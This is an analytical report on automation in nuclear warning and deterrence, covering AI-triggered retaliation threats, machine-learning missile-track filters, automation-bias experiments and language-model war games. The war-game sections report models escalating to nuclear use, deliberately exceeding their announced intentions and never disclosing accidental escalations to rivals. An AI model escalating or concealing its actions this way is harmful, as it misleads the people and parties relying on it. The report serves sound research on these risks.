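
Perimeter and the American proposal are both meant to deter an attack, but a state could also automate its weapons to frighten others into giving way. The reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A nuclear threat is often hard to believe because carrying it out would invite the state's own destruction, but it may be easier to believe if a computer will carry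 it out regardless.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. They asked respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there but did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one form of this threat, people kept control of the launch. In the other, artificial intelligence would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed in this scenario that the automated system was on.

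The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that didn't say a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who read both forms of the nuclear threat in random order.

When the threat was made explicit in the first experiment, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

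| Effect of automation | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

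In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when people kept control. MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

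In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a summary for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This fits the first public sample well. But among MPs, whose views matter more in a crisis, automation made the threat no more believable than an explicit threat under human control, and it changed their support for defying Russia by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

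The scenario also made the automated threat unusually convincing. Respondents were told as fact that Russia had switched the system on, whereas a real government would wonder whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a way to stop it. The experiments covered one country and one invented crisis, and they measured opinions, not decisions. They give some evidence that automation could help a state coerce others, but they don't show that it would.

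### Why a more credible threat is also more dangerous

Automation makes a threat more credible by taking away a leader's chance to back down, but a leader needs that chance to stop a launch when the warning is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader in full control would carry out a nuclear threat 40 percent of the time if NATO crossed the line. After a false report of a crossing, the leader would usually discover the error and would launch only 5 percent of the time. An automatic system with no override would launch every time in both cases. Automation would therefore make a launch two and a half times as likely after a real crossing and 20 times as likely after a false report.

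A secret override could reduce the danger without weakening the threat, as long as the other side did not suspect it. The second experiment offers some support for this, because the public still found the automated threat more credible when it was not told that a computer had the final say. But an override helps only if someone can recognise the error and use the override in time, and a state that wanted its threat believed would have to hide or deny it.

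The trigger in the Estonian scenario would also be much easier to set off by mistake than Perimeter's, because aircraft and conventional missiles are common in any war, while a nuclear explosion is rare and distinctive. If a nuclear launch depended on software like the Patriot battery's, which mistook a returning Tornado for a missile in 2003, a similar error could start a nuclear war. The public samples expected more accidents from an automated system, but the MPs did not, perhaps because they assumed a government would test it thoroughly before switching it on.

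## Machine learning in missile warning

An automated retaliation system would need software that could distinguish an attack from a harmless signal. Warning crews already use software to help them do this, and the US military wants to add machine learning, in which a program derives rules from labelled examples instead of following rules written by engineers. By late 2026 the best-documented American project was a filter that discards false missile tracks from satellite data. It could remove many routine false alarms, but it would not have caught most of the best-known past ones, because they did not begin with a satellite track.

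### What is in service and what is only planned

American warning satellites pick up far more false tracks than missiles. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force announcement, reports a workload of more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, or roughly five or six real events a month. Most of these false tracks are much less serious than the alarms of 1979 or 1983, because operators normally dismiss them before any senior officer hears of them.

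Northrop Grumman, a defence company, developed the filter for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) warning satellites. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event. At the rate Sodders gives, operators would still have to assess about 1,300 false tracks a month.

The Space Force expected to accept the filter for operations by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gives 2025 as the planned start. No public source appears to confirm that it entered service. Space Operations Command (2025) reports that a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software in September 2025, but this was part of a wider replacement of the ground system and does not show whether crews use the filter.

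Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see. But John Stengel, a Northrop director quoted in C4ISRNET's *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024), said the system would still show the operator an object that didn't seem like a real missile. Operators can correct the filter's mistake only if they see the track.

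In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to identify space and missile threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that it would combine video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports, and attach a confidence score to each alert. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst or feed "automated workflows". ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the software must classify and attribute threats even when the data are degraded, and that a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition. In a separate request that year, the Defense Innovation Unit sought a data network to connect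 all 13 of the Space Force's mission deltas, its main operational units, so that machines could exchange data directly.

Officials rule out letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials want artificial intelligence to speed up decisions and the delivery of orders, but insist that people remain in the loop or at least "on" it. Being "on" the loop means supervising the machine, perhaps with no more than a veto. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that AI would not replace people for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. These assurances cover the decision to launch, but a program could still determine which tracks an operator sees and how alarming they look.

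| Use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rule-based software that helps detect and track launches | In service for decades |
| Machine-learning filter for false satellite tracks | Developed and tried; no public confirmation of service |
| Software that combines sensors and intelligence into scored alerts | Pentagon seeking prototypes |
| Automatic detection of faulty warning sensors | A proposal |
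| Prediction of launches from activity beforehand | Prediction tools exist; their use in nuclear decisions is conjecture |
| Machine decision to use nuclear weapons | Officials rule it out |

### From a sensor track to an alarm

The program that sorts tracks into missiles and other things is called a classifier. In a satellite warning system, it could work like this:

1. An infrared sensor records bright spots, and software links spots in successive images into a track.
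2. The software calculates features of the track, such as its speed, its altitude and how its brightness changes.
3. The classifier combines the features into a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software raises an alarm.
5. An operator compares the alarm with other evidence and decides whether to report a launch.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, calculates the score as

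score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature and each *w* is its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and the constant *b* until real missiles in the examples tend to score high and everything else tends to score low.

Suppose a classifier uses two features, each from 0 to 1: how closely the track accelerates like a missile (*a*) and how steadily it glows (*g*). In this invented example, training has produced z = −6 + 4*a* + 5*g*. A missile with *a* = 1 and *g* = 1 gets z = 3 and a score of 0.95. A glint from a cloud, with *a* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.8, gets a score of only 0.17. But if several clouds catch the sun in turn, the glint may seem to accelerate. If that raises *a* to 0.9, the score rises to 0.83, and the operator cannot tell from the score alone that the light came from clouds.

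Larger models have many more weights, but they also output scores. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) compares three classifiers that divide their confidence among eight classes of flying object, with accuracies from 74 to 81 percent. The wider system can also answer with a group of classes, which the paper counts as correct if the group contains the true class. This is a sensible way to express doubt, but an answer such as "a civilian or military helicopter" would not tell an air-defence crew whether the helicopter was military, which is what the crew would most need to know.

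### Fewer false alarms, more missed launches

A classifier's threshold determines how its errors divide between false alarms and missed launches. The figures below are invented, except for the ratio of 1,200 false tracks to each real one. They assume 1,000 real launches and 1.2 million false tracks, about 15 years' worth at the rate Sodders gives.

| Score needed for an alarm | False alarms | Missed launches |
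|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240,000 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60,000 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1,200 | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 eliminates 99.5 percent of the remaining false alarms, but the system now misses 60 launches. How much those misses matter depends on whether they are independent. If the classifier missed each missile independently 6 percent of the time, a 200-missile attack would still produce about 188 alarms. But if all 60 misses involved one new type of missile, an attack with 200 missiles of that type might produce no alarm at all.

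States may set different alarm thresholds in the same software. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, report that American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming attack on their nuclear forces. They expect a state confident it could retaliate after an attack to take fewer risks with automation, because missing a warning would do it less harm.

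A better sensor or classifier can reduce both kinds of error. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) shows this for ground sensors that send out a drone whenever they detect an intruder. A more expensive sensor detects more intruders at the same rate of false alarms. The 80 percent reduction in Northrop's trial, with no real event lost, would be a similar improvement if it were repeated in service.

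The published result leaves some doubt about how often the filter would miss real launches, because Sodders does not give the number of real events in the trial. If the 100,000 tracks had the same share of real events as the monthly workload, about 83 were real. A filter that missed 3.5 percent of real launches would have about a 5 percent chance of missing none in 83. The researchers may well have included a larger share of real launches, which would make the result more reassuring.

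### Plenty of launches, almost no attacks

Machine learning works best when the training examples resemble the cases the program will have to classify. Satellites have recorded many missile tests, space launches and conventional strikes, so a classifier can learn to recognize a rocket engine. But there are no recordings of a large nuclear missile attack. A test usually involves one or a few missiles from a known range, while an attack might involve hundreds at once, with jamming and damaged sensors.

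Developers can fill the gap with simulations, but a classifier trained on them learns their assumptions about how an enemy would attack, and it may classify a simulation as a real attack. In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. A classifier trained on similar scenarios would probably have rated it as a likely attack.

A classifier can also misidentify unfamiliar objects. If it must divide its confidence among eight classes, it will do so even when an object belongs to none of them, and it may put most of its confidence in one class. Its score measures how closely the object resembles the training examples, not the probability that a missile is in flight. Stengel told C4ISRNET that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appeared. Until a weapon is added, the filter might reject it or mistake it for something else.

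Hand-written rules have the same weakness. The Soviet software that gave reflected sunlight its highest reliability rating in 1983 was not a modern learning system. Horowitz and his co-authors note that rule-based programs often perform poorly in new situations. But engineers can usually read the rules and find which condition triggered an alarm. Explaining why thousands of learned weights produced a high score can be much harder, especially in the few minutes before a president must decide.

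An enemy may also try to deceive the classifier, either to hide a real launch or to fake one. Horowitz and colleagues describe false inputs that cause a neural network, a common kind of learning system, to give a wrong answer with high confidence. They also describe tampering with training data so that the system learns the wrong patterns. In 2019 they knew of no complete remedy. Good results in peacetime tests are weak evidence of how the software would perform against someone trying to fool it.

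### Two sensors behind one score

Combining several sensors into one display saves time, but it can hide the disagreement that dual phenomenology is meant to reveal. Suppose an infrared satellite gives a track a score of 0.95 and a working radar gives it 0.05. The simple average is 0.50, the same as if both sensors had given an inconclusive 0.50. In the first case an operator should suspect glare or a broken sensor, and in the second the operator should wait for better data. An operator who saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart.

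Fusion software can also count the same evidence twice. If two independent reports each multiply the odds of an attack by ten, together they multiply them by 100. But if the first is a satellite detection and the second is an intelligence report that merely repeats it, the odds should rise only tenfold. The Pentagon's planned software would combine sensor data with intelligence reports, so it would have to track where each report came from. If it used a language model to summarise them, the model might also hallucinate a plausible claim that appeared in none of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists hallucination among the hazards of AI in nuclear command.

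A display can reduce these problems by showing each sensor's reading beside the combined score, much as officers in June 1980 could see direct sensor data beside NORAD's output. Horowitz and colleagues make a similar suggestion about Petrov's console, which displayed "missile strike" when the satellite had measured only a flash. If the screen had shown "flash", he would have had to interpret it himself, which takes longer but keeps the uncertainty visible.

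### How machine learning could prevent false alarms

The case for machine learning begins with the amount of data. The system produces 6,500 events a month, or about one every seven minutes. Stengel expects the amount to grow because more sensitive sensors also pick up more false tracks. With 80 percent fewer false tracks, the interval between events would rise to about half an hour, giving crews more time for each. Commanders could also make the sensors more sensitive without overwhelming the crews, and so miss fewer faint launches.

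Software can compare a new signal with more past events than a person could remember. Agahi describes a proposal to check the infrared signature of a suspected launch against those of known missiles. In 1983 a program with examples of glare from the same angle might have recognised the reflection within seconds. It could also have calculated that the sun, the satellite and the missile field were in line.

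Cross-checking against other kinds of information could help when sensors correctly detect a real but harmless launch. In 1995, a system with access to launch notices could have matched the research rocket's position and timing to Norway's letter announcing the launch, if someone had entered the letter.

Machine learning is also a promising way to detect faulty equipment. Agahi points to software that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings and warns operators that the source may be malfunctioning. Such a program might have flagged the missile counts in June 1980, which consisted of 2s and 0s and kept jumping. A filter that examined only satellite tracks would not have helped. NORAD fixed that fault without machine learning, so machine learning would be most useful for faults that engineers had not foreseen.

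Software can also account for context. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) gives the example of a sensor that is 80 percent confident it has detected Russian bombers. An operator might reasonably raise that to 90 percent for a detection over Kyiv and lower it to 0.01 percent for one over New York. The paper proposes automating this adjustment, which could stop many implausible alarms. But a surprise attack also seems implausible beforehand, so a program that gave context too much weight could dismiss a correct reading.

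Some experimental evidence supports combining people with software. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* (Ray, Conlon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a classifier, a false-data filter and a tool for comparing tracks with earlier ones, all trained on synthetic satellite data. Six Space Force operators tried it in a simulated live scenario. Operators and software together identified objects more accurately than the software alone, and the system was easier to use than current ones. This is a good argument for keeping the operators, but a test with six people and simulated data cannot establish how the combination would perform in a crisis.

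The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many of the experts who fear AI's effects on nuclear decisions also see possible benefits in early warning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks to give AI and how well it would do them.

### What evidence would settle the question

Developers could test a filter on real launches left out of its training data, including entire types of missile. If the filter classified these as missiles, or at least flagged them as unfamiliar, there would be less reason to worry about new weapons. If it rejected them with high confidence, even a large reduction in false tracks would not make up for that failure.

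Crews could also run the filter for several years without letting it hide anything, and record which tracks it would have discarded. Operators usually learn soon afterwards whether a track was a missile, so the record would show how often the filter would have discarded real missiles or kept false tracks. It would also show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten tracks with a score of 0.9 turn out to be real.

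Most of such a record would be routine tracks, so testers would also need to recreate the rare alarms. They could test the system with glare like that of 1983, realistic exercise data like that of 1979, or a sensor failure during heavy conventional fighting. The useful measure would be how many false warnings still reached senior officers and how many warnings of real launches the system delayed or lost, because it could remove thousands of harmless tracks a month without reducing the number of dangerous alarms.

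Present evidence suggests that machine learning has a good chance of reducing routine false tracks, because examples are plentiful and mistakes are soon discovered. The evidence gives much less reason to expect it to recognise the rare alarm that could lead to a launch, and is weakest for software intended to recognise an attack before it begins.

### Predicting a launch before it happens

American planners call action against a missile before it takes off "left of launch", because preparations appear to the left of the launch on a timeline. It can include cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes. It requires predicting that someone is about to fire.

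The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate. That rate is little guide to how well it would work for nuclear warning unless we know what the predictions were about, because common events are much easier to predict than rare ones. A program that always forecast "no nuclear attack tomorrow" would have been right every day since August 1945 but useless as a warning system.

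A false positive in this setting is a wrong prediction about an enemy's intentions, such as that it will attack this week. Radar can check a reported launch, but it cannot disprove this kind of prediction, because screens would also be empty before a real attack. Even if the week passes quietly, commanders may conclude that the enemy postponed its plan or that their own precautions deterred it. If they strike first, they may never learn whether the prediction was right.

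Spies and satellites can observe an enemy's preparations, but those can have more than one explanation. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch under attack because it fears a strike. The enemy's leaders may also not have decided yet, which would leave no settled intention to detect. There are no recorded nuclear first strikes between nuclear-armed states for a program to learn from, so at best it could report that something was unusual.

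During the Cold War, the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and notify leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to send reports that fitted their leaders' belief that Washington was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. The program's assessments then reinforced that belief. Soviet fears peaked in November 1983, when the Soviet Union reportedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO command exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN was only one cause of these fears, but it shows how a calculation can seem to confirm the assumptions that people fed into it.

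A similar loop could form between two states. If one readied its forces because of a false prediction, the other might ready its own in response, and there would then be real preparations for the first state's software to detect. According to The New Republic, retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has described the widespread use of AI to continuously track other states' nuclear forces as especially destabilising. A state that thought an enemy could find all its missiles would have more reason to fire them early.

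Better intelligence could also calm a crisis by reassuring leaders that no attack is coming, as Horowitz and colleagues argue. Rhombus officials say their system did this during hostilities between India and Pakistan, by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This is the company's own account, but the use is plausible. An early prediction also leaves time for a telephone call or closer surveillance. A mistaken prediction would do little harm if leaders responded in these ways, but it would be most dangerous if they treated it as grounds for a strike.

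## Experiments on whether people and language models question a false warning

A mistaken warning does little harm if the person who receives it questions it in time. NORAD's officers and Petrov did so, while the Patriot crews and the watch team on the Gettysburg did not. Such incidents are too few and too varied to show how often people would catch a machine's error, so researchers have run experiments. They have also run war games with language models, programs that generate text and could advise officials in a crisis. The experiments with people suggest that trained users are better at rejecting bad advice. The war games offer much less evidence about false warnings, because most test how a model acts toward a rival, not whether it treats a sensor report as possibly false.

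### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds that worked like this:

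1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.
2. A supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, recommended an answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.
3. The participant kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers described some teammates as extensively tested and trained, and others as still being tested. In a control condition, the teammate could not be reached and the first answer was final.

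Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers when the recommendation came from an algorithm. The table gives the estimated chance of a change at different levels of background.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as hearing about AI in the news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
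| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming or using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little overestimate both the technology and their understanding of it, and those who know more recognise its limits. The pattern fits this explanation, but the evidence on the most knowledgeable people is thin because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

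Changing an answer can also be the right choice, since a participant who was wrong and accepted good advice had used the algorithm well. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer to a teammate's.

### Cadets were harder to mislead

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias directly, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice.

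When the algorithm was wrong, members of the public had an estimated 18 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 8 percent for cadets. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public. The estimates adjust for this, so skill probably does not explain the whole difference.

The cause of the difference between the cadets and the public is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets also all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were future officers without years of experience on a warning crew.

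The cadets were less easily misled than the public, which still weakens an assumption behind the first experiment. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that there was no reason to expect the public to perform this task differently from the people who would do it in a real operation.

Scepticism can also lead people to reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues note that in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. In their experiment, they classify about 45 percent of the public's rounds and 44 percent of the cadets' as rejections of correct advice.

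These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers counted cadets as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the totals suggest that the analysis included cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of these rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it cannot have left out many in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed.

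Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the teammate as extensively tested. This label gave no information about whether a recommendation was correct, because the researchers had decided that at random. Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' behavior a sensible response to evidence of reliability, which it would be in most real settings. In 1983, by contrast, the computer's highest reliability rating made Petrov more suspicious.

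### How the task differs from a missile warning

Participants identified the aircraft before they received any advice. Patriot operators saw the software's classification first, which may make it harder to form an independent view. An officer at a command post also cannot see a distant missile field and has to compare one instrument with another. Both differences could make people more likely to accept a false warning than the experiments suggest.

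The teammate in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, whereas real warning software is usually right about routine signals. A good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a filter that has worked well for years could therefore be poorly prepared for its first serious mistake.

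The main results also combine false alarms about friendly aircraft with missed enemy aircraft, although the two errors have very different consequences. People might accept one more readily than the other, especially if they fear being killed or blamed.

### A president with fifteen minutes

A virtual-reality experiment called *The Nuclear Biscuit* more closely resembles a nuclear warning. The participant plays an American president who learns that early-warning systems have detected missiles heading for the United States. The president has 15 minutes to respond, and the military options would kill between 5 million and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World* by IFSH, the German institute that helped develop the experiment.

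According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tested students and Washington policy professionals in late 2021. In a seminar summary from the program, they say the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. The finding is about how people respond to a reported attack and does not establish how often they would recognise a false report.

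People's responses may depend on which options an adviser gives them. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, a 2026 essay, describes research in which many people chose not to launch when that was one of the listed options. When it was not listed, most chose some form of retaliation, even if they were deeply uneasy. A president who is given only strike options may therefore be less likely to wait for confirmation than one whose list begins with waiting.

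### Early war games with language models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of how language models act in a crisis. In one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries and scored how far they escalated. Most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

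Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

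### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation with three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

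Payne reports that 95 percent of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets and not whole cities. The share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may be lower, because the figure counts every game in which a side reached that level of the ladder or a higher one, and two of the higher levels are threats to attack cities. An accident built into the game could also push a side to that level or higher.

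| Highest level reached was at least | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an announcement that weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row represents three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice turned a lesser action into it.

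GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The model had just as much time to think under a deadline, but waiting would lead to certain defeat, much as a president who waits may lose the missiles in their silos. The games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from theirs.

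### Accidents that rivals took for attacks

The accidents are the part of Payne's simulation most relevant to false alarms. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The program told that model that the change was an accident, but showed its rival only the resulting action.

The 46 accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that a move had been unintended, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Models also interpreted their rivals' accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias".

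Payne compares the models' tendency to treat accidents as deliberate to the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances. The comparison is reasonable, but the models had little evidence of an accident. They also often exceeded their announced intentions on purpose, so a rival that treated a surprise as deliberate would frequently have been right. The failure to disclose accidents is more revealing, because the model that made the move had the correct information and could have included it in a public statement.

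In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, but an accident turned it into an all-out attack. Gemini's prediction was fairly close to what GPT-5.2 intended, and Gemini could not have predicted the accident, though Payne presents the case as a failure of prediction.

An accident in this game differs from a false warning because the attack has really happened, and the rival is mistaken only about why. In June 1980 there were no missiles, and officers could discover this by checking their sensors, which Payne's models could not do because they had none.

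### A report that the enemy is about to strike

One of Payne's scenarios comes closer to a false warning. In it, a model reads that intelligence agencies have "high confidence" that its opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike, and that failing to act first means certain destruction. Both sides apparently received this report about each other before either had made a move, so the report described preparations that neither had yet chosen to make.

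The responses varied. In a game against Gemini, Claude first pulled its forces back. It pointed out that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderate, with significant gaps, and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. It later escalated and won.

Gemini started an all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. Its stated reasons were that the time for striking first was running out and that GPT-5.2 had made repeated warnings and was using nuclear weapons more. By then Gemini had information beyond the original report.

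Claude's response shows that a language model can notice a contradiction in its briefing and treat a warning with caution, but one opening move is weak evidence that it would do so reliably. Payne did not design the scenario to measure this, and the instructions strongly pushed models to accept the report.

### Why another test found so little nuclear use

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 written crisis scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and asked the models to recommend one of five responses to each: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending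 on the model.

Part of the gap comes from what the two studies count. Jensen and colleagues report a share of answers, while Payne reports a share of games, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If a model used a nuclear weapon in 2 percent of independent choices, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

That is still well below 95 percent. Payne's game also gave the models a running score, a rival that could exploit restraint, and rules that usually rewarded the more forceful move. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap, and how restrained or dangerous a model looks can depend on the test.

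The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the combinations of model and crisis question. For 24 percent, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked a model only once would not know that another attempt might have produced very different advice.

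### Objections and replies

These results could reflect the wording of the prompts. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models an identical history of a conflict and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. They also cite Shrivastava and colleagues' *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), which found that rewording a crisis, or just running it again, changed a model's decisions.

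Jensen and colleagues accept the point and accounted for it in their study by repeating the questions, shuffling the answers and measuring the effect of extra sentences. Telling a model that its country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and attacks by 8 percentage points. It raised the rate for two other models by about 4 points and had no significant effect on the remaining five. Changing the country had a larger effect, with an average rate of 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

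Payne's scenarios also resemble the Cold War, which could lead models to imitate stories from their training data. He replies that the models behaved very differently when given the same background and kept their distinctive styles whichever side they played. This is good evidence that the background did not determine every outcome, but the scenarios and scoring could still have pushed all three models towards force.

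The models had nothing real to lose, either. Touchent found that several refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Payne accepts that his crises are artificial and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He sees the games as a way to learn where a model's reasoning resembles a human leader's and where it differs. But no people played his game, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so neither study can show whether people would have done better.

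### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given a language model a false sensor report and measured whether the model questioned it. Existing experiments include other kinds of misleading information, but most offer no way to investigate it.

| Study | What could mislead | How the person or model could check |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Wrong advice about an aircraft | By looking at the picture again, in the easier rounds |
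| Payne, accidents | A rival's unintended escalation | No direct way; only the rival knew |
| Payne, first-strike scenario | A report that the rival is preparing to attack | Only by comparing it with the briefing and the rival's moves |
| Jensen and colleagues | Ambiguities in a written crisis | No option to ask for more information |

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that last limitation. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the crises, it accounted for 12 of 64 answers. Across the whole study, most alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or added conditions to them. This suggests that a fixed list of options can hide some of the models' caution, though probably not enough to change the overall pattern.

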